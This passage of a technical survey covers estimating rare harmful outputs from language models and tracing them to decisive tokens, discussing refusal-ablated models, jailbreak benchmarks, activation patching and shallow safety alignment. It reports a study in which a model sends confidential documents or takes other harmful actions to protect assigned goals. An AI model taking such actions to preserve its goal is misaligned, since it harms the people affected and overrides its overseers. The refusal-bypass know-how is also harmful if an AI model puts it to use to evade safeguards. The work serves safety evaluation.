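On harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, the outcomes were more common. The reference probabilities for the three categories in the main results were 0.026, 0.038 and 0.0025, and each method had 1,024 samples per run. The combined version's estimates were closer to the reference in all three categories than those of importance sampling or twisted sequential Monte Carlo. But in the first two, they varied at least as much as plain sampling estimates would at that sample size, so splitting is hardly worth using when V is about 0.03. The combined version seemed clearly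 better than plain sampling only in the third category, the rarest, and that result is based on five runs.

Because all the text comes from the original model, the researcher can also reuse the same responses after changing the definition of a restricted outcome. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity in stages, which raised its probability from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates from the reused Weighted Ensemble samples stayed within 15% of the reference. Reused samples from the two methods that rely on a proposal underestimated the probability by more as the definition widened, from 16% and 20% at the first stage to about 60% at the last, because those proposals had concentrated on the narrower kind of toxic text. Importance sampling with some of the target distribution mixed into the proposal would remain unbiased under the new definition, but a small batch could still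 miss most of the added responses.

### Using V as a guide

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo combines guided sampling with copying. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, keep a set of partial responses and score each one with a learned function ψ, called a twist, that predicts how promising it is. After each new token, a response receives the weight

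[p(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] × ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix)

The method then copies responses with high weights and drops those with low weights. At the last token, the judge's label replaces the twist in the numerator. To estimate V, the researcher averages the weights at each step and multiplies the averages together.

The ideal twist is proportional to the expected final score from a given prefix. For a yes/no label, that expected score is V. If q is the original model and the twist is exactly V, the weight of a new token is its lift. A token that raises V tenfold gets ten times the weight of one that leaves it unchanged. The twist can also change the sampling directly, by multiplying each token's probability by ψ and rescaling. If ψ equals V, this gives the ideal proposal for importance sampling. A predictor like the one Einbinder and colleagues trained could serve as an approximate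 twist.

Errors in the twist do not bias the estimate, but they can make it much less precise. A good twist is hardest to learn when the outcome is rare, because the training method needs restricted responses as positive examples. If plain sampling takes too long to produce them, the method has to generate approximate examples using the partly trained twist. In tests by Liu and colleagues, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful responses in the category where they had a probability of 0.0025, although 1,024 plain samples would be expected to contain two or three.

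Zhao and colleagues also offer a way to detect such failures. The average logarithm of the estimate never exceeds log V, so ordinary runs give a lower bound. If the researcher has one genuine restricted response from the model, a second kind of run keeps that response among the candidates throughout. The average logarithm is then at least log V, which gives an upper bound. A large gap between the bounds shows that the sampler is missing important responses. Plain sampling can supply the genuine response if it finds even one, so a large batch may be worthwhile for this check even though it is otherwise inefficient.

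### Extrapolating from less safe models

In the post that drew the comment about limiting the proposal, Pernice and Aranguri estimate V without sampling the rare outcome from the original model. They use Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. At each token, they combine the two models' logits using a parameter α. Setting α to 0 gives the altered model, 1 gives the original, and values in between give models that comply with harmful requests at intermediate rates.

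They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate was roughly linear in α when the rate was below 50%. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, starts at α = 0.95 and moves towards the altered model in steps of 0.05, with ten rollouts per step, until at least half comply. It then works back towards the original with up to 100 rollouts per step, stops when none comply, and extends a fitted line to α = 1. For example, if the rates at α = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.033, the line would predict about 0.0012 for the original model.

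A single choice between two tokens would produce this pattern. Combining the logits makes the log odds linear in α, and for a rare token the odds are almost the same as the probability. The pattern can depart from a line when responses can reach the outcome by several routes. A route that is unimportant in the altered model may become less likely more slowly than the others and account for most of the restricted responses at α = 1. The curve would then flatten, and the extrapolated value would be too low. The stopping rule can instead make the extrapolated value too high. At a true rate of 0.005, a batch of 100 rollouts contains a restricted response only 39% of the time, and when it does, the measured rate is at least 0.01, twice the true rate.

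The researchers tested the method on HarmBench prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 rollouts. They measured how well the estimates separated prompts with at least one compliant response in 100,000 rollouts from those with none. Extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts, and it did better than importance sampling. But the test only measures how well the estimates rank prompts, so estimates that were all 100 times too high would have scored just as well. The importance sampling in the comparison also drew every response from the fully altered model, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues used.

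### Methods that return responses

To find which tokens lead to restricted content, a researcher needs responses as well as an estimate of V. Only some of the methods provide responses.

| Method | Source of the samples | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Original model | Nothing extra | Responses with equal weights |
| Importance sampling | Altered model | Token probabilities from both models | Weighted responses |
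| Weighted Ensemble | Original model | A way to group prefixes | Weighted responses with shared prefixes |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Original or guided model | A learned estimate of V | Weighted responses with shared prefixes |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Interpolated models | A second, less safe model | A number |

Bounded trees of likely continuations, like those that Kapoor and colleagues searched, can also supply responses with known probabilities.

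Choosing a base path requires the weights, because an altered model might produce one kind of restricted response in half of its samples even though the original model almost never writes it. To choose a typical example, the researcher picks among the restricted responses with probability proportional to their weights. Rollouts along the chosen response should come from the original model, since V describes that model.

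In the Weighted Ensemble example, the 500 promising places came from at most ten original prefixes. If 400 final restricted responses all descend from one of these prefixes, they share an opening because the method copied it, not because it was produced independently in 400 samples. The shared first tokens may still matter, but the number of copies is not evidence that they do. Repeating the whole procedure from new starting samples shows whether the same opening keeps appearing.

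Logit Path Extrapolation collects restricted responses, but they come from the interpolated models, and the fitted line doesn't provide weights for them. A researcher could calculate each response's probability under the original model and under the interpolated model that produced it. That would turn the procedure into importance sampling, with the usual problem of highly variable weights.

### Rare outputs and rare inputs

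All these methods estimate how often one prompt leads to a restricted response when the model samples its tokens. Other researchers keep the model deterministic, so that only the input is random, and estimate how often it produces a rare output. Wu and Hilton set out this problem in 2024, and Parulekar and Liu (2026) follow them in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The aim is to estimate how often the model's most probable next token is a particular target token when inputs are drawn from a specified distribution.

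The two kinds of rarity require different tests. Suppose a model always gives a restricted response to one prompt in 10,000 and never to the others. Greedy responses to 50,000 prompts would reveal about five cases, while sampling 50,000 responses to one randomly chosen prompt would almost certainly reveal none. If V were instead one in 10,000 for every prompt, the overall rate would be the same, but the greedy test would find nothing and the repeated sampling would find about five cases.

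Parulekar and Liu estimated probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in transformers with one, two or four layers. Their method applies multilevel splitting to the model's final internal activations instead of its text. It raises a threshold on the target token's score in stages, discards activations that fall below it, and makes small random changes to copies of the rest. The estimate is again a product of conditional probabilities, and it depends on a fitted model of which activations are typical. An activation that passes every stage may not correspond to any real input, so the method gives no example to trace.

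Their work on scoring estimators applies to both problems. Common measures of error for rare events use the logarithm or the reciprocal of the estimate, which makes them infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero. This is a nuisance because methods that search for rare events often return zero. Parulekar and Liu define the loss for an estimate *e* of a true probability *r* as

∫ from r to e of (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

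The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α, unrelated to the interpolation setting, controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. When α is above 1.5, the loss penalises underestimates more than equally large overestimates. When it penalised both about equally, the new splitting method did better than the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone screening for dangerous failures might reasonably prefer the earlier method, but the less biased estimate is better for comparing V before and after a token.

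The two problems have the same mathematical form. *Low probability estimation in language models*, a post about the input problem, notes that the input distribution can itself be the output of a generative model. If the input is a sampled response and the deterministic function is the judge, the probability being estimated is V. But the methods don't transfer as easily, because Parulekar and Liu study a single output token, while a judge usually has to read a whole response.

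Deployment involves both kinds of rarity, and Angell and colleagues combine them by estimating V for a set of prompts and using the results to predict the worst case among new ones. If a share F of prompts has a V no higher than some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

With F = 0.999 and 1,000 new prompts, for example, the chance is 63%. They calculated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. But they appear to have split the paraphrases at random, which would put versions of almost every query in both parts. Predictions for new queries would probably be less accurate.

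## Tracing a rare outcome to the tokens that lead to it

To trace a rare outcome, a researcher collects restricted responses with one of the estimators from the previous section, uses some of them as base paths, and estimates V along each with rollouts from the original model. V rises to 1 along each of these paths and never does along a greedy refusal. But the estimator may return responses that the original model would almost never write, and V near the start of a path may be too small to measure with ordinary rollouts.

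### Choosing which responses to trace

When an altered model supplies the restricted responses, their importance weights measure how well each one represents the original model. Suppose the altered model produces 1,000 responses, of which 200 are restricted. Of these, 190 begin with an eager offer to help and have a weight of 10⁻⁸ each, while the other ten begin more cautiously and have a weight of 0.01 each. The estimate of V is 0.0001, and almost all of it comes from the ten cautious responses. Picking one of these 200 at random would give an eager response 95% of the time, although only about one in 50,000 of the original model's restricted responses would begin that way.

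Rollouts along an eager response would not reveal the mistake. They might show V rising from 0.0001 to 0.9 at the eager opening, and this would correctly measure what the original model does after those words. But the weights would then imply that the original model writes that opening only about twice in a billion responses, so the trace would explain a failure that hardly ever happens. Drawing base paths in proportion to their weights avoids this mistake.

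The weights also indicate how many different responses the sample effectively contains. A common measure is the effective sample size:

(Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

For the 200 restricted responses above, the effective sample size is about 10. If one response had 90% of the total weight and nine others shared the rest equally, it would be about 1.2, and nearly every draw would select the same base path. The researcher would then need more samples before tracing anything, because the dominant response may be an accident of one batch.

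A single restricted response can also be used to find others. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses transition path sampling, a method from physics and chemistry. Applied to a language model, the method cuts a response at some point, generates a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The researchers used it on TinyStories-8M, another small story-writing model, and looked for stories that were very hard to read or had extreme probabilities. Acceptance depended on a numerical score, so the stories could move gradually towards the rare outcome.

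For restricted content, a simpler version would start from a restricted response, have the original model write each new ending, and keep only the endings that the judge labels restricted. (Sampling restricted responses in exactly the right proportions also requires a correction for their length.) Each attempt is a rollout from a prefix of the current response, so the share of restricted endings at a given prefix estimates V there. The search for new base paths therefore also provides a rough trace of V without extra sampling.

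However, the new responses will mostly share the original's decisive tokens. If V is 0.95 after those tokens and 0.0001 before them, nearly every later cut produces another restricted response, while a cut before them produces one only about once in 10,000 attempts. As with the copied prefixes in Weighted Ensemble, starting again from independently sampled responses reduces this problem.

### Why jumps and lifts pick different tokens

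Suppose V is 0.0001 at the start of a response. A token with probability 0.01 raises V to 0.01, a later token with probability 0.01 raises it to 0.95, and the response then ends in restricted content.

| Step | Token probability | V before | V after | Jump | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 100 |
| Second token | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 95 |
| Rest of the response | – | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

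The jumps add up to 0.9999, which is 1 minus the starting value of V. The second token accounts for 94% of the total and the first for 1%. The lifts multiply to 10,000, which is 1 divided by the starting value, and the two tokens contribute almost equally. A search for jumps above 0.2 would find only the second token, while a search for lifts above 10 would find both.

The two measures differ because a jump depends on how likely the outcome already was:

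jump = V before × (lift − 1)

Both tokens make the restricted outcome roughly a hundred times as likely. The first raises V from 0.0001 to about 0.01, a tiny change in absolute terms, while the second raises it from 0.01 to almost 1. If two equally important steps must both occur, the later one will produce a much larger jump in V simply because it comes later.

A gradual climb shows the same effect. If each of 189 tokens has a lift of 1.05, V rises from 0.0001 to about 1. The last 14 tokens produce about half of the total jump, even though their lift is the same as that of the others. A plot of V would look flat for most of the response and then rise steeply near the end. A plot of the logarithm of V would be a straight line, because equal lifts become equal steps.

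Jumps are more useful for deciding where to stop or redirect a response. After the first token, 99% of responses still end harmlessly, so stopping them all would block 99 harmless responses for every restricted one prevented. After the second, only 5% end harmlessly. Lifts are better for explaining how the model reached an unlikely outcome, because they include the early steps that made the later jump possible.

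A large lift does not show that many restricted responses contain the token. As in the first worked example, the share of restricted responses from a prefix that pass through a token is the token's probability times its lift:

share = p(token) × V(after) / V(before)

The first token's share is 0.01 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 1, so every restricted response contains it. The second token's share is 0.01 × 0.95 / 0.01 = 0.95. The remaining 5% reach restricted content by another route after the first token. The product of the two shares is 0.95, so 95% of all restricted responses to the prompt contain both tokens. The eager opening from the earlier example has a lift of 9,000 but a share of only about 0.002%, so its lift alone would be misleading.

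These figures don't show whether the second token would still lead to restricted content without the first. A researcher can test this by replacing the first token, keeping the rest of the path through the second token, and running new rollouts from there. If V stays near 0.95, the first token mattered mainly because it made the later text more likely. If V falls close to zero, the second token's effect depends on the first. The model might rarely write the altered prefix itself, so the test shows how the tokens interact but not how often the combination occurs.

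### Measuring lifts when V is very small

A lift is a ratio, so its relative error depends on the number of restricted rollouts found on each side of the token. With 100 on each side, and V small on both, the relative standard error is about 14%. In the two-step example, finding 100 restricted rollouts would take a million rollouts before the first token and 10,000 after it. After the second token, where V is 0.95, 100 rollouts in total would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.02.

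The restricted responses already collected can replace the million rollouts. Rearranging the formula for the share gives

lift = share / p(token)

The researcher can read p(token) exactly from the model and estimate the share by counting, using the importance weights if an altered model produced the responses. If all of 100 independent, equally weighted restricted responses contain the first token, the share is between 97% and 100% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the lift is between 97 and 100.

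This works only where many restricted responses share a prefix. Once their wording diverges, each prefix may have just one response left, and counting can no longer estimate the share among restricted responses. The researcher then needs rollouts, or importance sampling from that prefix if V is still very small.

The averaging identity gives a useful check on estimates of V, because V before a token must be at least p(token) × V(after). In the example, V before the second token must be at least 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. Thirty rollouts from that prefix would include no restricted responses about 74% of the time, making the estimate of V zero and the estimated lift infinite. Another 30 rollouts from after the token, combined with the token's known probability, would be enough to show that the zero was wrong.

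The lifts along a response resemble the stages of multilevel splitting, which also breaks a rare probability into factors. *SCARCE* (2026) describes choosing useful intermediate events automatically as an open problem for such methods. Tokens with large lifts on a few traced responses could suggest where to group prefixes in the next run. They should not be the only guide, because grouping by known routes to the outcome could make the estimator worse at finding new ones.

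### Exact sums over a bounded tree

Rollouts can miss an unlikely branch by chance. Bounded continuation analysis, which Kapoor and colleagues used in their tree searches, instead lists the most probable continuations of a prompt and adds up the probabilities of those that a judge labels harmful. At each prefix, it keeps the most probable next tokens, taking just enough to reach a total probability of α but never more than *k*. It repeats this for each new prefix until the continuations are *L* tokens long.

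Kapoor and colleagues used α = 0.99, *k* = 2 and *L* = 8. Each prefix therefore has at most two branches, and the finished tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 continuations. Discarded tokens go into a category called "unknown", and the method does not increase the probabilities of the remaining tokens to compensate. Bounded harm reachability is the total probability of the harmful continuations.

The same tree can also give a value at every prefix through backward induction, which works from the ends of the continuations to the prompt. Each finished continuation has a value of 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The value of an earlier prefix is

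value(prefix) = Σ p(token | prefix) × value(prefix + token)

where the sum includes only the tokens that the method kept. This is the averaging identity with the discarded branches counted as harmless. One pass through the tree gives the value at each of its 511 or fewer prefixes, and from these a researcher could calculate a jump and a lift for every token. Kapoor and colleagues describe the procedure but report only the value at the prompt.

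Those jumps would need a correction for the discarded branches. Suppose a prefix has two retained tokens with a total probability of 0.7, and the value after each is 0.1. The formula gives the prefix a value of 0.07, so both tokens seem to have a lift of 1.43, even though the outcome may not depend on which token the model chooses. Applying backward induction to the unknown category too shows how large this error could be. If a prefix has a harmful value of 0.07 and an unknown share of 0.3, the true probability of a harmful eight-token continuation is between 0.07 and 0.37.

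On 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, none of the four models gave a harmful greedy response. Their bounded harm reachability differed by a factor of about 100:

| Model | Harmful greedy responses | Bounded harm reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.002 |

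To check the scores, the researchers used 30 of the requests in 18 adversarial versions each. They sampled 100 responses to each of the 540 prompts and had a different judge label them. Prompts with higher reachability usually had more harmful samples. The rank correlations were the 0.53 to 0.73 mentioned earlier, and the ordinary correlations, which compare the values themselves, were between 0.59 and 0.83. The relationship remained positive in a regression that accounted for differences between requests and between versions.

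This supports using the scores to rank prompts, but it is weaker evidence for the small values in the table. The check used adversarial prompts, while the values in the table came from direct requests. With 100 samples, a prompt with a V of 0.002 would produce no restricted responses 82% of the time, so the check couldn't verify probabilities that small. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged the tree's continuations, and Qwen2.5-7B missed most restricted responses in Gao's tests. Gao used different instructions and complete responses, so the error rate may differ, but missed cases could partly explain the low scores.

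The limit of two branches is a serious problem for rare outcomes. If the two most probable tokens at each position have a total probability of 0.7, the tree contains only 0.7⁸, or about 6%, of the probability after eight tokens. If two tokens always reach the 0.99 threshold, it contains at least 92%. The threshold can also exclude important tokens. In the two-step example, if a single refusing token has the remaining 0.99 probability at the start, the method would keep only that token and exclude the 1% token that appears in every restricted response, so the calculated value would be zero.

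Eight tokens are often only the first few words of a response. A judge may detect a willingness to help in them, but the model can still refuse later, and it can also produce restricted content after an opening that looks harmless. The result is therefore the probability of an opening that the judge labels harmful, which can be higher or lower than V.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explain that a partial tree gives a guaranteed lower limit on V if the labelling rule, once it labels a prefix harmful, also labels every continuation of that prefix harmful. A rule that flags any response containing a banned word meets this condition, since later text can't remove the word, but a judge that evaluates the whole response may not. If a partial tree contains only finished responses, however, their probabilities add up to a valid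 lower limit on V under any labelling rule, provided the labels are correct.

The limit is valid however the researcher chooses the branches, so Nazeri and colleagues choose them to search for rare outcomes. They add a vector to the model's activations to favour branches that seem likely to become harmful, but use the original model's probabilities in the sum. Unlike a search of the most probable tokens, this method can find restricted responses that begin with unlikely tokens. The sum may still be far below V, because even a large tree contains only a few of the possible wordings.

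Allowing more branches or longer continuations quickly becomes impractical. Ten branches at each of eight tokens could produce 100 million continuations, and two branches at each of 30 tokens could produce about a billion. A better approach would combine a small tree with rollouts. For example, the researcher could build the tree around a restricted response, keep that response's own tokens even if they are unlikely, and add a few alternatives at each position. Running 30 rollouts from each of 256 endpoints would take 7,680 rollouts. Backward induction from the estimated values would then show the effect of combinations of tokens, which branching one token away from the base path cannot show.

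### Inserting each of two tokens before an action

The most direct way to test a token's effect is to compare two prefixes that differ only in that token. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, made this comparison with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though the outcome was a harmful action in a simulation rather than restricted text. Each scenario gave the model a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful, such as sending confidential documents to an outsider. Combining 14 goals with 18 harms produced 252 such conflicts.

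In the test, the model first chose between the harmful option and refusal by giving a single letter. The researchers then told it to act, and it had to make one tool call that either carried out the harmful action or declined it. For each conflict, they used ten versions of the prompt with different questions and option orders. They sampled five actions per version: three after a letter the model had sampled, one after an inserted harmful letter, and one after an inserted refusing letter. This gave 12,600 responses, of which 5,040 followed an inserted letter.

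The inserted letter almost completely determined the action. Using a regression that adjusts for the wording and order of the options, Jaipersaud and Creager estimate that the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after the harmful letter and 3.4% of the time after the refusing one. The raw rates are similar, at 98.5% (2,483 of 2,520) and 2.8% (71 of 2,520).

Inserting both letters gives equally precise estimates even when the model would almost never choose one of them. The researchers then combine the results with the model's own probability of making each choice. Let *w* be the probability that it chooses the harmful letter, *q*₁ the probability of a harmful action after that letter, and *q*₀ the probability after the refusing letter. The overall probability is

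P(harmful action) = *q*₀ + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *w*

This is the averaging identity for two tokens. The researchers calculate *w* directly from the two letters' logits, dividing the difference by the temperature and converting the result to a probability. With the estimated values, the formula becomes approximately 0.034 + 0.947*w*.

To test whether the same *q*₀ and *q*₁ work for every conflict, the researchers predicted actions in conflicts left out of the fitting. The two shared values reduced prediction error (log loss) by 0.592 per response compared with always predicting the average rate. Letting the values vary with the type of conflict and the strength of the model's preference reduced it by only another 0.013, so the letter seems to have a similar effect across most of these conflicts.

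The average prediction error is a weaker test where harmful actions are rare. If *w* is 0.001, the formula gives a harmful-action probability of about 0.035. The harmful letter has a lift of 28 but contributes only 0.001 of this, or less than 3%. The rest comes from responses in which the model chose refusal and then acted harmfully anyway, so the estimate depends heavily on *q*₀. If *q*₀ were actually 0.001 for such a conflict, the total would be about 0.002, nearly twenty times lower. The small gain from fitting separate values doesn't rule this out, because few of the conflicts may be so one-sided.

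The setting also makes a strong effect likely. The inserted letter stands for an option already described in the prompt, so it indicates the model's decision, and in the next step the model has one tool for each option. In ordinary text, a decisive token might be a common word with no obvious connection to the outcome, and the model could continue in many ways. The result shows that paired insertion can measure a token's effect very clearly, but it does not suggest that most restricted responses depend this strongly on a single token.

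The researchers put 94 of the conflicts into fictional scenarios, and the model chose harm more often when the response format was less constrained. When it had to choose a letter, its average probability of choosing harm was 37.5%. It chose the harmful action in 47.8% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it made a tool call. The facts of each conflict were the same, so a value measured with one format may not apply to another.

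In the most realistic version, the model had to read messages in a simulated mailbox and work out that a harmful action would preserve its goal. Only 2.8% of 1,880 runs ended in a harmful action, but 84% ended with neither a harmful action nor a refusal, so the rate is low mainly because so many runs never resolved the conflict. Among the remaining 16%, between one in six and one in five ended in a harmful action. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model assigned the labels, and one of the researchers checked 30 of them and agreed with 25.

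Jaipersaud and Creager separate the two effects by writing the harmful-action rate as a product:

P(harmful action) = P(resolved) × P(harmful action | resolved)

A lift can be split in the same way. A token might make a restricted outcome more likely because the model finishes more responses, or because a larger share of the finished ones are restricted. In the change from a sentence to a tool call, the share of responses that resolved the conflict fell slightly, from 91.7% to 86.9%, while the harmful share of those responses rose from 52.1% to 84.9%. The overall harmful rate was 1.54 times as high, and the whole increase came from the larger harmful share.

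### Tracing activations from two prefixes

Once rollouts have confirmed a token, a researcher can use it to study the model's internal calculations. The researcher starts with two prefixes that are identical except for that token, such as the path through the second token in the two-step example and the same path with a substitute that leads to a refusal. V is 0.95 after the first prefix and might be about 0.0005 after the second. The researcher then uses activation patching, which means running the model on both prefixes, copying part of the activations from the substitute run into the original run, and measuring how far V falls.

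Single-trace tracing has no such comparison. It can show which activations are large or which earlier tokens the model draws on, but many of these would be the same if the response were about to end differently. With two prefixes, the activations before the changed token are identical, because each position in these models depends only on itself and earlier positions. Any difference in the outcome must therefore come from the changed token's position.

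Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, apply a related method called causal mediation analysis to six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. They compare a harmful prompt with a harmless one that differs by a few words, so their pairs differ in the request and not in the response. They copy activations from the harmless run into the harmful run and measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The indirect effect of a component is

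|P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(patched) − P(harmless)|

where each P is a set of next-token probabilities and the vertical bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between two sets. A positive effect means that patching the component moved the probabilities closer to those of the harmless run.

The researchers found the largest positive effects in the late layers, but negative effects in the final one. Within the late layers, the effects came mostly from the MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Their effect reached about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attention blocks, which move information between positions, mostly had effects near zero. The researchers conclude that harmful responses arise from failures in late MLP blocks, and that a sparse set of neurons then determines whether the model complies.

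The evidence for this conclusion is limited. Two requests on different topics lead to different next tokens even if the model would answer both. In the paper's case study, patching three late layers changed the most probable next token from "calor" to either a full stop with a line break or "shelter". None of these tokens shows whether the model would comply or refuse. Individual groups of neurons had no statistically significant effect, but this could happen if many neurons each made a small contribution, so it is not good evidence that only a few neurons are responsible.

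The results for whole layers are also hard to reconcile with the described method. The researchers say they replaced the activations at every position in a layer. If two prompts have the same number of tokens, the remaining layers should reproduce the harmless run exactly, so the indirect effect should equal the full starting difference at every layer. Instead, the effects are near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last one, which suggests that the code replaced only part of each layer's activations or that the positions did not line up.

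The same problem would affect two response prefixes that differ only in their last token. Replacing the whole state at that position, in any layer, would give exactly the substitute's next-token probabilities, so every layer would seem equally important. To locate the effect, the researcher has to patch smaller components, such as one attention or MLP block at a time. This part of Ganguli and Moraffah's approach is the most useful here because it divides a known difference between two runs among the components that might carry it.

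The effect should also be measured on the finished response. For a given component, it is

V(with the token) − V(with the token, component patched from the substitute)

After the component is patched at the changed token's position, the model generates each rollout normally, and the judge labels the result. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with one attention block and one MLP block, so testing all 56 blocks with 100 rollouts each would take 5,600 rollouts. The largest effects would then need new rollouts, for the same reason as the largest jumps.

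The first token in the example is much harder to trace this way. V is only 0.01 after it, so a component responsible for half of its effect would lower V to 0.005. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 2,400 rollouts on each side. If the second token depends on the first, the researcher can instead keep the second token in both prefixes and change only the first. V would then be 0.95 after one prefix and close to zero after the other, and 100 rollouts per component would again be enough to find large effects.

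## Where in a response restricted outcomes are decided

Researchers use four methods to find where in a response the outcome is decided: they resample from a prefix, insert or remove text, read the model's next-token probabilities, or read its activations. Only resampling and changes to the text can test how a token affects the outcome. Probabilities and activations may predict the outcome even when later tokens could still change it. Most of these studies measure refusal, which is far more common than restricted content and easier to label, and their results apply only indirectly to rare restricted outcomes.

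### Before the response begins

The prompt usually determines whether a model refuses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* trained a simple classifier on the activations of seven models at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the greedy response would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen refused prompt higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

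The test set contained 250 harmful and 250 harmless requests, which made the task easier. Qwen2.5-7B refused about 76% of similar harmful requests and answered 94% of the harmless ones, so a classifier based only on whether a request was harmful would have an AUROC of about 0.86. The model's activations gave 0.993, which recognising harmful requests would not have been enough to achieve. The researchers chose which layer to read using the same 500 requests, so the true figure may be slightly lower.

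Some of this information appears only at the end of the prompt. Chat models receive a few fixed formatting tokens after the user's request, which mark where the response should start. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, removed these tokens and counted how many harmful requests three models still refused. The share refused fell from 100% to 85% for Llama2-chat-7B, from 96% to 59% for Llama3-Instruct-8B and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. These drops show that the formatting tokens affect refusal. However, the researchers identified refusals by matching common phrases, so some responses not counted as refusals may still have been harmless.

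At the last token of the request, the model's activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token, they grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the first of these tokens, but those for accepted harmless requests at the second.

None of this prevents a sampled token from deciding the exceptional case. Every response to a prompt starts from the same activations, which determine the probabilities of the first token but not which token the system draws. If P is the probability of a yes/no label for a given prompt, the variation in that label over many prompts and responses has two sources:

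variance of the label = variance of P between prompts + average of P(1 − P)

The variance of P comes from differences between prompts, and the average of P(1 − P) comes from sampling. Suppose half of the requests are harmful, and a model refuses 98% of the harmful ones and 2% of the others. The prompt then accounts for 92% of the variance in refusals. Suppose also that V is 0.019 for each harmful request, as in the first worked example, and zero for each harmless one. The prompt then accounts for only 1% of the variance in restricted outcomes, and sampling for the other 99%. From the prompt alone, a classifier could predict refusals almost perfectly but could not predict which responses to a harmful request will contain restricted content.

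### The opening tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) that safety training acts mainly on the start of a response, which other researchers call shallow safety alignment. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, summarise the finding as changes concentrated near the first few output tokens. If training changes little after those tokens, a response that has not refused by then may continue much as it would have before the training.

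To measure how much training has changed a model at each position, a researcher can give the model the same text before and after training and compare the next-token probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here *p* and *q* are the two versions' probabilities, and the sum is zero when they are equal for every token. Wang and colleagues used this measure on maths problems, with models trained by reinforcement learning. The divergence peaked within the first two positions and stayed small afterwards.

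A difference in probabilities doesn't show that those positions matter, so the researchers also had the untrained version of Olmo-3-7B continue from openings written by the trained version. Its accuracy rose to the trained version's level, which means most of the benefit of the training came from the opening. This supports the general idea behind shallow alignment, though for maths and not for refusals.

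*Refusal-Gated Decoding* includes a more direct test with refusals, using an existing method called SafeDecoding. A safety-tuned model influences the first two tokens of a response, and the original model samples the rest. The table compares this method with ordinary sampling from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 2.

| Benchmark | Harmful requests refused: ordinary | Harmful requests refused: first two tokens changed | Harmless requests answered: ordinary | Harmless requests answered: first two tokens changed |
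|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 86% | 100% | 88% | 34% |
| XSTest | 91% | 98% | 89% | 56% |
| WildJailbreak | 72% | 93% | 93% | 71% |

Changing two tokens was enough to make the model refuse many requests that it would normally answer. SafeDecoding chooses those tokens without randomness, but the lack of randomness can't explain the extra refusals. Under greedy decoding, which removes randomness from the whole response, the model refused only 74% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests and answered 89% of the harmless JailbreakBench ones.

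These openings pushed the model towards refusal. Moving a model away from refusal seems harder, at least when it departs from its usual opening by chance. On harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B normally refuses, 43% of its samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but most of those samples were still refusals.

In a larger test, the researchers took harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sampled about 10,000 responses to them at each of three temperatures.

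| Response | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent response that doesn't refuse | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclear | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Between temperatures 1 and 2, the share of refusals with a standard opening fell by 25 percentage points, but the share of coherent non-refusals rose by only 2 points. The model had many ways to refuse, so losing the most common opening usually made little difference. The same recovery can make a substituted token look unimportant. This result also limits the argument about shallow alignment, because the exact words of the opening matter less than whether the model starts to refuse.

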